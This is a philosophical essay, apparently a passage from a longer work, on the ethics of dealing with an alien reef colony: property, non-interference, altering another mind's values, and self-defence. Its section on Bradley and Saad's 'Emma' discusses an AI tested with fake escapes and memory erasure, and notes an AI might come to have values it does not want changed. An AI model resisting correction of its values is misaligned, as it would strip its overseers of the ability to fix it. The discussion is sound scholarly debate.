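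Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if the paperclip-lovers took distant galaxies that belong to nobody, but he considers this a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things, as Clippy does. The paperclip-lovers would be like a country that beats another to uninhabited territory. We may defend ourselves against an invading army, which is what Clippy resembles, with force that would be out of the question against such a rival. We may compete with the paperclip-lovers for those galaxies, but if we attacked them to stop the waste, we would be the aggressors.

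A utilitarian will find this distinction puzzling, since the same galaxies end up as paperclips either way. Carlsmith replies that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for force, the closer we come to either constant violence or a world in which everyone wants the same thing. The utilitarian can agree and still say that we should take over if we could do it all at once and without bloodshed.

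In another of Carlsmith's cases, a man wakes up in an alien civilisation that he is strong enough to take over. The aliens are peaceful and do not suffer, but they are not very happy, and they spend everything they have on paperclips. Carlsmith thinks the man should mostly leave them alone and perhaps find himself another planet. Anyone who agrees seems to think that boundaries matter for more than keeping the peace, because the man could take over without much risk to himself.

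The weakest part of the story is the assumption that the dominant group will keep to the rules. A group with most of the money and votes can change the rules, including those about who owns what. The paperclip-lovers could, without breaking any rule, pass a law giving every unclaimed asteroid to whoever has the largest factory. Carlsmith admits that minimal rules of this kind could still allow a bleak future, even one without love or consciousness. The paperclip-lovers' neighbours would therefore have good reason to seek constitutional limits well before they became a minority, but not to raid the warehouses.

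### What belongs to a mind nobody has met

The paperclip-lovers have title deeds and garden fences. The colony has neither, as far as the crew can tell, and it has never agreed to human rules about property. Carlsmith asks when something becomes someone's, and whether wild animals have rights to their territory, but does not try to answer. Writers on space law have made several proposals, which Freitas collects. They give quite different results for the deposit under the reef:

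| What a species owns | Who proposed it | Is the deposit the colony's? |
|---|---|---|
| The resources it uses | McDougal, Lasswell and Vlasic, 1963 | Only if it uses the mineral |
| Its "zone of sensitivity", beyond which space is free like the high seas | Haley, 1963 | If mining would affect what it senses |
| Its living space | Fasan, 1970 | Presumably, since it lives on top of it |
| Its whole solar system, which it may one day need | Sylvia Engdahl, 1974 | Yes, along with everything else the crew can reach |

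The first proposal favours miners most. Under it, if local inhabitants lack the knowledge to make the fullest use of their resources, "we regard them as having lost an opportunity." By this standard, visitors in 1800 could have taken all the uranium on Earth, because hardly anyone had a use for it. The standard also depends on our recognising when a resource is in use. A surveyor who did not know what a cemetery was might report that the land was unused. The colony might need the mineral as an anchor, or for some purpose that takes a century to become apparent.

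Engdahl's proposal has the opposite fault. A species' future needs matter, but if they gave it a claim to every rock around its star, a stranded crew would not be allowed to pick up a pebble. Haley's version is attractive because it starts from what affects the being itself. But it is too narrow if it lets us take anything whose loss the owner will not feel, since emptying a forgotten bank account is still theft.

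The best the crew can do is presume, until they have reason to think otherwise, that the colony has a claim to what it occupies, maintains and seems to depend on, and that this claim weakens with distance. The presumption is only as strong as the case for thinking that the colony matters at all, since a rusting pipe also occupies the seabed but has no claim to it. If the crew use human standards of efficient use to decide what the colony owns, they will be judging how it uses its resources before they have accepted that any resources belong to it.

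### Leaving it alone as the default

If the crew know neither what the colony wants nor exactly what belongs to it, it seems sensible for them to keep their hands off. In 1966 the writers of *Star Trek* made this a standing order for their starship crews, who were never to interfere with the normal development of an alien society. A more modest version of the argument goes like this:

1. If you do not understand a mind, whatever you do to it is more likely to harm it than to help, just as a random adjustment to a working clock is more likely to stop it than to improve it.
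2. You may not be able to undo the harm.
3. If you leave the mind alone, you can still act later, when you know more.
4. So you should leave it alone until you know more.

The argument is persuasive about a mind that is doing well, but it does not support leaving minds alone forever, and it does not depend on whatever evolved without us being good. The anthropologist Magoroh Maruyama, whom Freitas quotes, thought it a mistake to treat a culture as perfect just because it took thousands of years to develop, since cultures keep changing anyway.

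It is not obvious what leaving a mind alone involves. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, points out that a society might change merely by learning that a more advanced one exists. Strict non-interference would then require complete concealment. According to Radulescu, Haley listed ways humans might affect aliens without meaning to, including radio waves, light signals, engine heat, germs, and human ideas and customs. By that list, playing the colony's own patterns back to it counts as an intervention, but recording the light it gives off anyway does not, as long as the instruments are too far away to disturb it.

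Observation can wrong someone even when it changes nothing. If you read a neighbour's diary through a telescope, she has grounds for complaint, though the diary is unchanged. The crew may be doing something similar if the colony's light is its thinking and not a public conversation. Unlike the diary reader, they have an excuse, because they can only find out whether the light is private by studying it. They would lose that excuse if they discovered that it was private.

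Avoiding all influence may matter less than leaving the other side free to refuse it. The historian W. H. McNeill thought that contact with aliens might have no drastic effects on us if we could choose what to accept. If we had no choice, especially in a direct physical confrontation, he expected the end of human civilisation as we have known it. Freitas reports this as a warning about what might happen to us, but it applies equally to what we might do to others. The crew could put a lamp at the edge of the bay, where the colony can ignore it, instead of sending another probe in among the branches.

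Premise 3 fails when the other mind is in trouble. Suppose the colony's branches start turning white and dropping off. The crew think there is a 60 per cent chance that this is a disease and a 40 per cent chance that it is how the colony reproduces. They have a chemical that would save ten branches if it is a disease but kill thirty young colonies if it is reproduction. If a branch and a young colony count equally, treatment would save six and kill twelve on average, so the crew should hold off. They should treat only if they are more than 75 per cent sure that the branches are diseased.

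Holding off is the better choice at 60 per cent, but if the branches are diseased, ten that the crew could have saved will die. People disagree about how bad it is to let something die compared with killing it. Fasan treated helping as a matter of ethics and not of law, while Freitas counted a failure to preserve order as a wrong in itself. On either view the crew have a reason to help, but their ignorance stops them acting on it. The default of holding off therefore weakens as they learn more, and it would lose most of its force if the colony managed to ask for the chemical. When someone has asked for help that is easy to give, it would be perverse to refuse on the grounds that she should develop naturally.

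### Mining the reef

The crew can keep watching and send signals the colony can ignore. Entering is harder to justify, because the colony may have dismantled the first probe to keep them out. If the crew treat that as a refusal for now and are wrong, they lose little, since they can try again later. But if they mistake a refusal for curiosity, they will be sending machines into the home of someone who has already objected.

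Mining the deposit to meet a company's quota looks much worse. The crew should presume that the colony has a claim to the mineral, because it lives on it, and a missed quota is a poor reason to override that claim. The company's case would be no better if the colony only piled the mineral in heaps, because the colony would value the heaps as a paperclip maximizer values paperclips. The crew could think the heaps a waste of good ore, and could compete for deposits that nobody had reached, but they would have no right to clear the heaps.

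The far edge of the deposit, where nothing grows, is a better place for the crew to start. They could remove a small amount, watch for a season and stop if the colony changed its behaviour. This would still be risky, because the ground may be connected in ways they cannot see, and a slow creature might take longer than a season to react. But it would test the presumption where the colony's claim is weakest, with a change small enough that the crew could probably reverse it.

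Three stranded people who need the mineral to get home have a much better case. Fasan's second rule does not cover them, because it excuses a species from suicide, and humanity will survive their deaths. A more useful comparison is the philosopher Joel Feinberg's hiker, who breaks into a stranger's cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think he may do this but owes the owner for the furniture. His emergency does not permit him to kill her, though, so the comparison supports taking some of the colony's mineral but not dredging up the colony.

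The crew would then owe the colony something, but they have little idea what it would accept. If the colony kept the metal from the probe, they could start by leaving it some scrap.

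## Stopping harmful practices and changing another mind's values

So far the colony has destroyed only a probe. Suppose the crew now see it do something worse. The colony releases several hundred small buds, which drift about the bay for a season exchanging patterned light. Then its branches draw nearly all of them in and dissolve them, and the buds flash faster and faster until they go dark. If the buds are minds, this harms them, whereas a taste for filling a garage with paperclips harms no one. The crew would want to know whether they may stop the colony from doing this, and whether they may change it so that it no longer wants to.

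### Three Worlds Collide

The novella *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) is about almost exactly this problem. Yudkowsky wrote it partly to illustrate his views on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A human ship investigating an exploded star meets a ship of crystalline, insect-like aliens. The aliens send over an enormous archive, apparently in friendship, full of pictures of adults chasing and eating their own young.

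*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* explains how the custom evolved. The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of offspring at a time, kept them in shared pens and could not feed them all. Each parent gained by adding children to the pen, but the tribe raised more survivors if the adults ate some of them. Tribes therefore punished any parent who hid a child or went easy on her own. Honour and friendship later grew out of the same emotions, and the aliens' word for "good" means to eat children. They now have the technology to limit births but refuse to use it. About one child in a hundred survives, and the others, who are old enough to talk, protest as their parents eat them.

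The crew call these aliens Babyeaters and cannot agree on what to do about them. The pilot wants to fetch an army and rescue the children, but has no answer when a colleague asks what will happen when the children grow up. Altering the species to have one child at a time would leave adults who loathed themselves for being unable to eat babies. Even persuasion is risky, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and punish anyone who fails to punish wrongdoers. If the humans convinced them that the custom was wrong, the aliens might hunt one another down until none were left.

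Then a third ship arrives. It belongs to the Superhappies, who have abolished pain, embarrassment and unhappy love among themselves, and who feel other creatures' suffering as their own. They are far more powerful than the humans. In *The Super Happy People*, the human commander, Akon, tells their envoy that the Babyeater children are "unwilling victims". The envoy sees human children much the same way. When Akon protests that humans have chosen to keep pain, she answers that human children have not, and that a hurt child just wants the pain to stop and does not contemplate its meaning.

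The Superhappies propose a bargain in which all three species would change. Humans would lose their pain, and the Babyeaters would eat only offspring that had never been conscious. The Superhappies would take up art and humour, and everyone would adopt a diluted version of the Babyeaters' custom. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies intend to change them anyway.

In the first ending, humanity accepts. In the second, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity incapacitates Akon with a drug, and the ship blows up the star that connects the Superhappies' route to Earth. Fifteen billion people live on a planet orbiting that star, and most have no time to leave. Humans keep their ability to feel pain, but the Superhappies are still free to remake the Babyeaters.

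### The symmetry argument

The story suggests an argument against remaking anyone:

1. Suppose we may remake the Babyeaters because their values horrify us.
2. Our values horrify the Superhappies. They can say of us much of what we say of the Babyeaters, that our children suffer unwillingly and that their parents could prevent it but won't.
3. A reason that permits one species to remake another permits any species in the same position to do so.
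4. So the Superhappies may remake us.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either give up the first premise or find a relevant difference between the two cases. The crew in the second ending do neither, and they sacrifice billions of people to escape a treatment they are content to let the Babyeaters undergo.

An obvious difference is that the Babyeaters have victims. On this view, we would intervene because they kill children who want to live, not because the custom horrifies us, and we would leave alone a Babyeater who only wrote poems praising it. This is a much better reason than the one in premise 1, but the Superhappies can point to victims too, since human children get toothache and leukaemia.

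The victims are not harmed equally. A child whose parents eat her loses the rest of her life, while a child with a grazed knee usually goes on to a life she is glad of. But some human children die slowly and in pain. If aliens offered a cure and the parents refused it because suffering builds character, most of us would want a court to overrule them. So the appeal to victims would justify the Superhappies in doing something for human children, though much less than they propose. It would not justify altering adults who are harming nobody. A reader commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, the part that contains the bargain, suggested that humans could have pain switched off by default and turn it on if they chose. This would protect the children and leave the adults free to suffer.

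*Consent* might also separate the cases, since most human adults want to remain capable of grief. But adult Babyeaters approve of their custom too, including those who once ran from their own parents. Their approval should count for little, because only one child in a hundred survives to give it, and the survivors cannot waive the claims of the other ninety-nine. Human adults who say their childhood pain was worth it are at least judging their own pain, and most human children live long enough to make that judgment. This difference seems real under me-and-you morality, but it would not persuade the envoy, who says that human choices matter less to her species than to ours.

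Perhaps the symmetry fails because we are right and the others are wrong. If eating children really is wrong, and a life with some pain in it really is acceptable, then changing the Babyeaters would correct a mistake, while the Superhappies would be making one by changing us. But every side believes it is right, so if whoever is right may remake everyone else, in practice whoever is confident and strong will do it. The Babyeaters, for example, send the humans a long and sincere argument from what they take to be universal principles. They say that eating most of your children speeds up evolution, and that evolution and survival matter everywhere.

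Being right would not be enough to justify forcing values on another mind. Carlsmith asks whether it would be acceptable to force an objectively true set of values into everyone's brain, and thinks it would not, writing that "Christians need not endorse inquisitions." Most people already accept a limit like this. They would think it acceptable to argue with a brother who is wrong about vaccines, but not to secretly give him a drug that makes him agree.

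Someone who thinks morality rests on human values rather than objective moral truth can still sincerely condemn the Babyeaters for eating children. She can also consistently think that rescuing the children is right and that remaking humanity is not. But she has no argument that a Superhappy would have to accept. The symmetry argument therefore shows that horror is a poor reason to intervene, not that all interventions are equally bad. Protecting victims is a better reason, and we have to accept that others may sometimes have that reason to intervene against us.

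### Human sacrifice and the Spanish conquest

Europeans have claimed to be protecting victims before. Vitoria denied that Spaniards could make war on the Americans merely for sins against the law of nature, but he thought they could defend innocent people from tyranny, such as human sacrifice or being killed for food. He argued that Spaniards could forbid these practices without the Pope's authority because everyone has a duty to rescue a neighbour from unjust death. He thought this held even if all the inhabitants approved of the rites and wanted no help, since they had no right to hand over themselves or their children to be killed.

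These two positions are consistent, because Vitoria justifies force by the injury a custom does to somebody, whether or not the custom is unnatural. In a lecture on diet and self-restraint shortly before *De Indis*, he concluded that a war on this ground must stop when the practice stops, and gives the victors no right to the inhabitants' goods or land. In *De Indis* he was less strict, and allowed the Spaniards to replace the rulers if nothing else would end the rites.

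In 1550 Charles V suspended new conquests and summoned a panel of theologians and lawyers to Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly conquer Native Americans before preaching to them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar who had translated Aristotle, argued that it could, and Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapas, disagreed. They addressed the panel separately. Sepúlveda spoke for about three hours, and Las Casas then read from a manuscript for five days.

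| Sepúlveda's reason for war | Las Casas's answer |
|---|---|
| The Americans commit idolatry and other grave sins. | Christian rulers have no jurisdiction over unbelievers who were never their subjects. |
| They are slaves by nature, in Aristotle's sense, so wiser people should rule them. | They have cities, laws and crafts, and govern themselves. |
| Conquest will make it easier to convert them. | War teaches people to hate the religion of those who attack them. |
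| War will save innocent people from sacrifice. | War will kill more innocent people than it saves. |

The last reason is the hardest to dismiss, and Las Casas accepted a duty to protect the innocent. But he disputed the number of victims, and both men had reasons to choose the figures they did. Sepúlveda said that the inhabitants of New Spain, roughly modern Mexico, had sacrificed more than twenty thousand people a year. Las Casas replied that the number was not even fifty, and that the Spaniards sacrificed more people to greed every year than Indigenous Americans had sacrificed to their gods in a century.

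Las Casas also argued that the sacrificers had made an understandable mistake. They believed they owed their gods human life, the most precious thing they had, and all their authorities agreed. This is a good reason not to punish them, but their sincerity did not make them less dangerous to their victims. The argument about numbers is stronger, though it depends on the facts. In *Three Worlds Collide*, the Babyeaters eat ten times as many children each year as there are adults, so in about five weeks they eat as many children as a war of extermination would kill adults. If only the number of deaths mattered, the humans should exterminate the Babyeaters. Anyone who finds this appalling must think that the adults also have claims, and that a rescuer has to look for a way to stop them without killing them all.

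Most of what the Spaniards did was not rescue. They had conquered Hispaniola and Cuba, where there was no comparable practice of sacrifice to stop. They put the survivors to forced labour, which saved nobody from sacrifice, and they stayed in Mexico after the public sacrifices had ended. In 1503 Queen Isabella had allowed her subjects to enslave cannibals who resisted them, which gave slavers a strong reason to claim that the people they wanted to sell were cannibals. The panel at Valladolid never issued a collective verdict, and both speakers claimed to have won.

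Sepúlveda could say that a rescue is still a rescue when the rescuer has mixed motives. That is true, and if a man pulls you out of a river hoping for a reward, you should still be glad he did. But rescuing you does not entitle him to take your house. Someone who uses victims as a pretext will usually do things that do not help them, and will stay after they no longer need help. So the crew should be suspicious of themselves. If they conclude that they must clear the reef to protect the buds, they should ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion about a reef with no mineral under it.

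The crew also don't know whether the buds are victims. The buds may be just loose tissue, or dissolving may be how a bud's memories return to the colony. The crew could put a mesh shelter in the bay, with gaps that admit a bud but not a branch. If buds crowd into it when the branches begin to move, and stay there, the crew will have some evidence that the buds want to escape, and will already have protected a few of them. If the buds ignore the shelter, the crew will have done little harm.

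### Stopping an act and altering a mind

The shelter would not change what the colony wants. Altering the colony to make it lose interest in the buds would be a much deeper intrusion. Carlsmith points out that we imprison murderers, and sometimes kill them, but do not directly reprogram their minds to make them kinder. Nobody knows how to do this precisely, but he thinks it would be a particularly horrible kind of coercion even if we could.

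Carlsmith nevertheless thinks changing another mind's values could sometimes be justified. Suppose you see a Nazi about to kill five children, and your only weapon fires a dart that will permanently make him kind, loving and disloyal to Hitler. He would not agree to this even after reflection. Carlsmith thinks you may fire, since you would be allowed to shoot him dead if you had bullets. The dart is justified because he is about to commit murder, so you may not use it on a law-abiding woman stacking boxes of paperclips in her garden, however much you dislike her values.

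The dart remakes the man's character, which is far more than the rescue requires. Five minutes of unconsciousness might have saved the children, and you may use the dart only because the gun contains nothing milder. A society that could lock him up or guard the children would not have that justification. Likewise, if the humans could guard the Babyeaters' pens, they would not need to alter the adults. The adults might be miserable, as the ship's expert on aliens predicts, but she goes too far when she says that killing them would be kinder. The humans could ask the adults what they wanted and offer the alteration to any who chose it.

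The rescued children are different because they do not yet want to eat anyone, so their guardians would have to decide whether to let that desire develop. C. S. Lewis worried about this kind of power in *The Abolition of Man*, where he imagined one generation gaining the ability to set the values of all later ones. He contrasted old birds, which teach the young to fly, with a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought that teachers could avoid being poultry-keepers only if they believed in an objective morality that bound them as well as their pupils.

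Carlsmith thinks other things matter more, such as whether the person consents, understands what is happening and can leave. It also matters whether the influence works through argument or directly on the neurons. He also distinguishes creating a mind from altering one. If you could create either Alice, who would love paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy, choosing Bob would not enslave him. Breaking into Alice's house at night and rewiring her to be like Bob would be different, because Alice already exists and does not want it. A young child is somewhere in between. Her parents cannot simply follow her values, because those are not yet settled.

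So the humans would do less wrong by raising Babyeater children without the appetite than by removing it from adults. The Superhappies could make the same argument for changing human babies, who have no settled attachment to grief. But human parents have some authority over how their children grow up. Parents lose that authority if they eat their children and may lose part of it if they withhold painkillers, but they don't lose it by letting a child be sad when her grandmother dies.

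### Emma

A company that builds an artificial mind does not have to take it from parents, and it can shape the mind's values from the beginning. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) ask whether the company could do this without wronging the mind. *Aligning* an AI means making its goals match human values, which may be necessary to keep people safe. Bradley and Saad imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts out incoherent, passes through something like dreaming or psychosis, and eventually thinks as well as a normal adult.

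OpenMind then tests Emma by making her believe that she has escaped and watching what she does. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. It induces fear or stress whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It also gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. By the end she holds the values OpenMind wants, and they feel authentic to her. This stage takes just under two years, but for Emma it lasts about ten million years.

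Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. Two bear directly on her values. OpenMind *brainwashes* her, for instance by deleting her belief that humans should not dominate AIs, and it *stunts* her by limiting her ability to change her own values. The others include deceiving her, making her suffer and destroying many of her earlier versions. Bradley and Saad argue that a company would have to avoid or justify each of these wrongs to align an AI ethically, not that doing so is impossible. They think even a 1 per cent chance that Emma has interests like ours would demand a justification, so their argument does not require certainty about her moral status.

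Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind could not justify the tests by saying that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not have existed without them. In an example they take from Schwitzgebel, you steal $1,000 from a colleague and cannot excuse the theft by pointing out that you once got her a bigger pay rise. Any pleasures OpenMind gives the final Emma also do nothing for the earlier versions it deleted.

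A better defence is that an unaligned Emma might be a catastrophe for humanity. Bradley and Saad reply that her creators can hardly plead self-defence against a danger they knowingly created, and that she poses no immediate threat while she is confined. This is a convincing criticism of OpenMind, but the rest of humanity did not create her. If she were about to escape and kill people, they would still have a claim to protection despite the company's recklessness. The danger might then justify altering her, as it justifies the dart, but it would not justify building her or altering her to make her better at filing taxes.

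OpenMind could also deny that the early changes are brainwashing. At first Emma scarcely has beliefs or desires, so there is nothing for the company to override, and shaping her then is more like creating Bob than like rewiring Alice. I think this reply is right about the start of the process,

 but it weakens as Emma becomes coherent. Carlsmith notes that developers train present-day AIs by repeatedly adjusting them, and that somewhere along the way such a system might come to have values it does not want anyone to change. From then on, the developers would be rewiring Alice.

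Bradley and Saad's last challenge is for OpenMind to show that it is not wronging Emma in some way missing from the list. Because her mind develops so unusually, she may be vulnerable to *alien harms*, which humans cannot undergo or even imagine. Bats presumably have experiences we cannot imagine, so it is not far-fetched that some minds suffer in ways we cannot imagine.

It is too much to require proof that altering a mind will not harm it in some way nobody has thought of. No parent could prove that she was not harming her child in such a way, and leaving a mind unaltered might do it unimagined harm as well. Bradley and Saad mention alien benefits too, but set them aside. The possibility of such harm still gives us a reason for caution, because we know much less about altering a strange mind than about leaving it as it was. If the crew suppressed the light pattern that comes before the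 colony dissolves its buds, they might think they had removed an appetite when they had actually removed the colony's memory, or something for which humans have no word. They could reduce this risk by making small, reversible changes and watching whether the colony tries to undo them.

### Agreement that somebody has imposed

Emma may sincerely say afterward that she approves of what OpenMind did. Bradley and Saad do not think her approval would justify it. She could not have consented in advance to the process that produced her consent, and she cannot be well informed when the tests depend on deceiving her. Bradley and Saad also discuss Schwitzgebel and Garza's Sun Probe, an imaginary spacecraft designed to delight in diving into the sun for science. Even if it were acceptable to create a mind with such wishes from the start, that would not justify OpenMind's conduct, because OpenMind has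 to train Emma's wishes into her.

Consent normally permits something because the person could have refused, and her refusal would have counted. If OpenMind erases every "no" until it gets a "yes", it has given itself permission. The Spanish crown did something similar. From 1513 its soldiers read out the *Requerimiento*, which called on Indigenous Americans to accept the authority of the Church and the crown. It stated that if they refused, the Spaniards would make war on them and enslave them, and the resulting deaths would be their own fault. Soldiers sometimes read it in Spanish to people who did not understand the language, or to empty villages.

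An altered mind's agreement is no better as permission than a frightened villager's, even though the altered mind means what it says and the villager may not. The villager still objects and can say so when the soldiers leave, but altering a mind removes the objection, so no one can ever hear it.

Akon's position is closer to the villager's, since he accepts the Superhappies' bargain while facing a ship that his own cannot fight. The Superhappies offer to change themselves too, but one reader of *Three Worlds Decide* still called the deal "preposterously one-sided", while a reader of an earlier part, *Interlude with the Confessor*, never found the Superhappies that abhorrent. In the second ending, the officer drugs Akon because Akon is honest and would keep his word. There is a case for keeping even a promise made under threat, because if nobody did, a stronger side would have no reason to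 accept a surrender. That might oblige Akon to observe a truce, but it is hard to see how it could give the Superhappies permission to rewrite billions of people who had promised nothing.

An altered mind's new wishes still matter. Suppose the crew change the colony so that it enjoys bright light and welcomes the dredge. Its enjoyment gives them a reason to provide bright light. But they may not dredge just because the colony now welcomes it, since they made it do so in order to get rid of its claim. If people could cancel a claim by altering whoever held it, claims would protect only those whom nobody could alter.

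The colony might freely come to agree later. If it learned what the crew had done, had plenty of time to think and could reverse the change, a decision to keep the change would begin to look like its own, much as adults can make their parents' values their own. Emma cannot get this far while she is averse to examining her values. The crew would have to be sure that they had not also made the colony unwilling to change back.

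Imposing agreement can reduce what the stronger side is permitted to do. Once the dart has made the Nazi harmless, nobody may shoot him to protect the children. Likewise, if the crew alter the colony so that it stops dismantling probes, they lose whatever reason they had to use force against it, and they still have no right to the mineral.

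## Defence against a mind that may be hostile

Suppose the crew have left the colony as they found it. A diver is working at the edge of the bay when several branches bend towards her and close between her and the boat. She has a cutter, and a crewmate on the boat has an explosive that would kill the whole colony. Neither knows whether the branches are about to take her apart, as they did the probe, or are just moving with the tide.

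Almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks the diver may use some force if the colony is about to kill her. How much depends partly on *necessity*, which means she may not use force if something milder would do. In *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) imagines that a man who has long hated you drives a truck at you across a meadow. You cannot outrun it, but you have an antitank gun. Thomson thinks you may blow up the truck with the driver in it. But if you could stop him by waving the gun and shouting, you ought to do that instead. Likewise, the diver may not cut the branches if she can easily swim round them.

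A defender has to use a milder method only if it has a reasonable chance of working. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving you and breaking his arm has a 10 per cent chance, so killing him seems necessary. If breaking his arm had a 70 per cent chance, killing him may not be necessary. The defender's earlier choices may matter too. Someone who expects an attack and deliberately leaves his Taser at home has a weaker case for using his gun. Similarly, a crew that sends a diver among the branches with a cutter but no shield has a weaker case for using the cutter.

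*Proportionality* compares the harm a defender does with the harm she prevents. You may not use a flamethrower to stop somebody slapping you, even if nothing else will stop her. Thomson thinks you may not kill a thief to save your wallet. So if the colony is a person, the crew may not kill it to protect their probes.

The limit is much stricter for harm to bystanders than for harm to attackers. Many people think the victim of a murderous gang may kill several of its members to save herself, but killing one bystander is justified, if at all, only when it saves many lives. The diver therefore needs to know whether the colony counts as an attacker or as something closer to a bystander, which is a question about *liability*.

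### Whether an innocent threat is liable

Thomson changes her example to find out why you may kill the driver. In one version, a villain has injected him with a drug that has made him temporarily insane, so the attack is not his fault. In another, you are lying on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. The fat man will crush you to death but survive the fall himself. You have just enough time to move your awning, which would send him past the deck to his death on the road below. Thomson thinks you may kill in all of these cases, and she gives the same argument for each:

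1. You have a right that the man not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right, even if he is not at fault and even if he is not doing anything.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So he has no right that you not kill him, and you may do it.

Premise 3 is not enough on its own. Once you aim the antitank gun at the man who hates you, you will kill him unless he kills you, but he may not shoot you in self-defence. It is also not enough that you will otherwise die. If villains leave you starving in a dungeon with a baby, you may not eat the baby, because it is not about to violate any of your rights.

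Jeff McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, rejects premise 2. A charging tiger or a falling boulder can harm you but cannot wrong you, and he thinks the same is true of the falling man, who has no control over where he lands. For McMahan, someone is liable to defensive killing only if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and has no objective justification for posing it. He can be liable without being to blame. A careful driver whose car goes out of control towards a pedestrian is liable, because he chose to drive and knew that driving carries a small risk to others. But if a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb beside you, the man is not liable when he goes to make a call, because he could not have foreseen the danger.

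| Who is about to kill you | Thomson's account | McMahan's account |
|---|---|---|
| A man who hates you and is driving a truck at you | Liable | Liable |
| A careful driver who has lost control | Liable | Liable |
| A man whose phone will set off a bomb | Liable | Not liable |
| A driver whom a villain has drugged | Liable | Not liable |
| The falling man | Liable | Not liable |

McMahan admits that most people side with Thomson about the falling man. His own account also relies heavily on the difference between the driver and the man with the phone. Both ran a tiny risk of killing somebody, and it seems harsh for one to lose his claim to life because his risk was slightly easier to foresee.

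Thomson's account has trouble with people who are merely in the way. If someone maliciously blocks your only escape from a fire, he presumably violates your right. If rights violations require neither fault nor agency, someone who blocks it by accident violates your right too. But Thomson thinks you may not knock an innocent man who is in your way off a narrow bridge to escape a gunman. Critics add that on her account a falling stone would violate your rights. She could reply that only moral agents have duties, so only they can violate rights. That would exclude the stone, but it would also exclude the colony if the colony is not a moral agent.

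### A being that only seems threatening

In another of McMahan's examples, a murderer has escaped from prison. His harmless twin, who doesn't know about the escape, knocks at a house to ask for a phone after his car breaks down. The frightened resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. Most people think the twin may kill the resident in self-defence if he has to, even though the resident's mistake is reasonable. McMahan agrees, with some hesitation, because the resident at least knows he is about to harm someone, and it is therefore up to him to make sure he is not wronging that person.

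If the branches are only moving with the tide, the diver who cuts them is in the resident's position. She may have an excellent excuse, which would reduce or remove her blame, but Thomson insists that an excuse does not make the act permissible. If the colony is a person and the diver attacks it by mistake, it may defend itself against her.

Some people bring defensive force on themselves by seeming dangerous. If a prankster points a realistic toy gun at a stranger and shouts "Time to die!", many philosophers think the stranger does not wrong her by shooting. But the prankster knew that the gun and the words would frighten him, whereas the colony has probably never had the chance to learn what frightens a diver.

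The crew may also have started the fight. If they are dredging the reef to meet a quota and the colony attacks the dredger, they are in the position of the man in the truck and cannot claim self-defence when they shoot back. The stranded crew's position is harder to judge. McMahan describes a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a military target, knowing that the blast will also kill civilians across the border in a neutral country. McMahan assumes that the bombing is justified, but he thinks the civilians may still shoot the plane down, because the pilot would be wronging them, and that the pilot may defend himself. By the same reasoning, a stranded crew might be justified in injuring the colony to get the mineral, and the colony might be justified in resisting them. Other philosophers doubt that morality could permit anyone to kill a person to stop them from carrying out a justified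 act.

### Attackers who cannot understand

Suppose the branches really are about to kill the diver, but the colony does not know that she has any claim against it. Perhaps it could understand this but lacks the relevant facts. For example, it may mistake the diver's suit for a shell and expect her to grow another. In that case it resembles the man with the phone. Michael Otsuka, who also bases liability on responsibility, requires a threatener to be of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that they are dangerous. The colony does not meet the last condition, but it might later if the crew found a way to show it what happens to a diver without a suit.

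Or the colony may be unable to grasp that anyone else has claims, however much the crew explained. On McMahan's account, it would then be like the tiger and could never be liable. Thomson's account gives the same result if she answers the objection about stones by saying that only moral agents have duties. A colony that is not a moral agent would then have no duty to spare the diver, so it could not violate her right or lose its own claim by doing so. But it seems absurd that the diver must therefore let it kill her.

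The diver might be justified in defending herself because the colony's claim to life is weaker than hers. Almost everyone thinks Timothy Treadwell would have been justified in shooting the bear that killed him, and many would say this is because a bear has a lower moral status than a human. If the colony is more like a bear than a person, killing it to save the diver might be the lesser evil. But its failure to understand our claims would not show that it has a lower status, since a two-year-old who has picked up a loaded pistol does not understand them either.

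If the colony has full moral status, killing it to save one diver is not the lesser evil, since that only exchanges one life for another. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, think the diver may kill it anyway, because each of us may give our own life more weight than a stranger's. On this view the colony may fight back, which seems fair if neither side has done anything wrong. The crewmate on the boat may perhaps help the diver because of his ties to her, but a passing stranger should not intervene.

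Thomson thinks this permission cannot be right. If I may kill an innocent person to save my own life, it seems I may also eat the baby in the dungeon. And if the permission covers saving people I love, a man could lose his protection because nobody loves him. Defenders of the permission need further principles to protect bystanders, and have proposed some. Still, when an attacker cannot understand, this permission is more plausible than an appeal to liability, because the diver does not have to pretend that the colony has done something to deserve harm or forfeit protection.

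A few philosophers deny that anyone is ever liable to be harmed. Hereth argues for this in *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism*, partly from our duties to animals. On this view, even the man in the truck is not liable, so whether the colony can understand us makes no difference to its liability.

### When striking first is better than waiting

Thomson deliberately leaves aside cases in which the harm is only probable, but the crew have no other kind. Let *p* be the probability that the colony is hostile, meaning that it will kill the diver unless somebody stops it. Let *L* be the loss if they wait and it is hostile, and *M* the wrong of killing it if it is innocent. The expected loss from waiting is *pL*, and the expected wrong of striking first is (1 − *p*)*M*. So striking beats waiting only if

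*pL* > (1 − *p*)*M*, or in other words *p* > *M* ÷ (*L* + *M*).

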